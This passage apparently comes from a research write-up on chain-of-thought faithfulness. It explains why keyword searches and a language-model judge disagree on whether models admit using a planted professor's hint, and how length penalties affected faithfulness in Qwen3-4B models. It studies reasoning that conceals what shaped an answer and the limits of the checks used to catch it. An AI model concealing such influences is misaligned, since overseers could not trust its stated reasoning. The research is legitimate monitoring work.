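The results disagree mainly because they define faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The later experiments had a language model judge whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C but that it must think independently, and then chooses C. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but the judge doesn't. A model trained to be brief probably drops many such remarks, which lowers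 its keyword score without hiding anything the judge would count.

The experimenters checked this on Arora and Zanette's own models. With the keyword search, they reproduced the earlier results for all but one version. With the judge, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger.

Shorter responses tend to be more faithful, but shorter length accounted for less than half of the increase in the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B model. This model was also more likely to report using the hint when asked a follow-up question, even when the chain of thought shown to it came from the original model. The cause is unclear. Moving the hint between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt changed the keyword rates considerably, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests.
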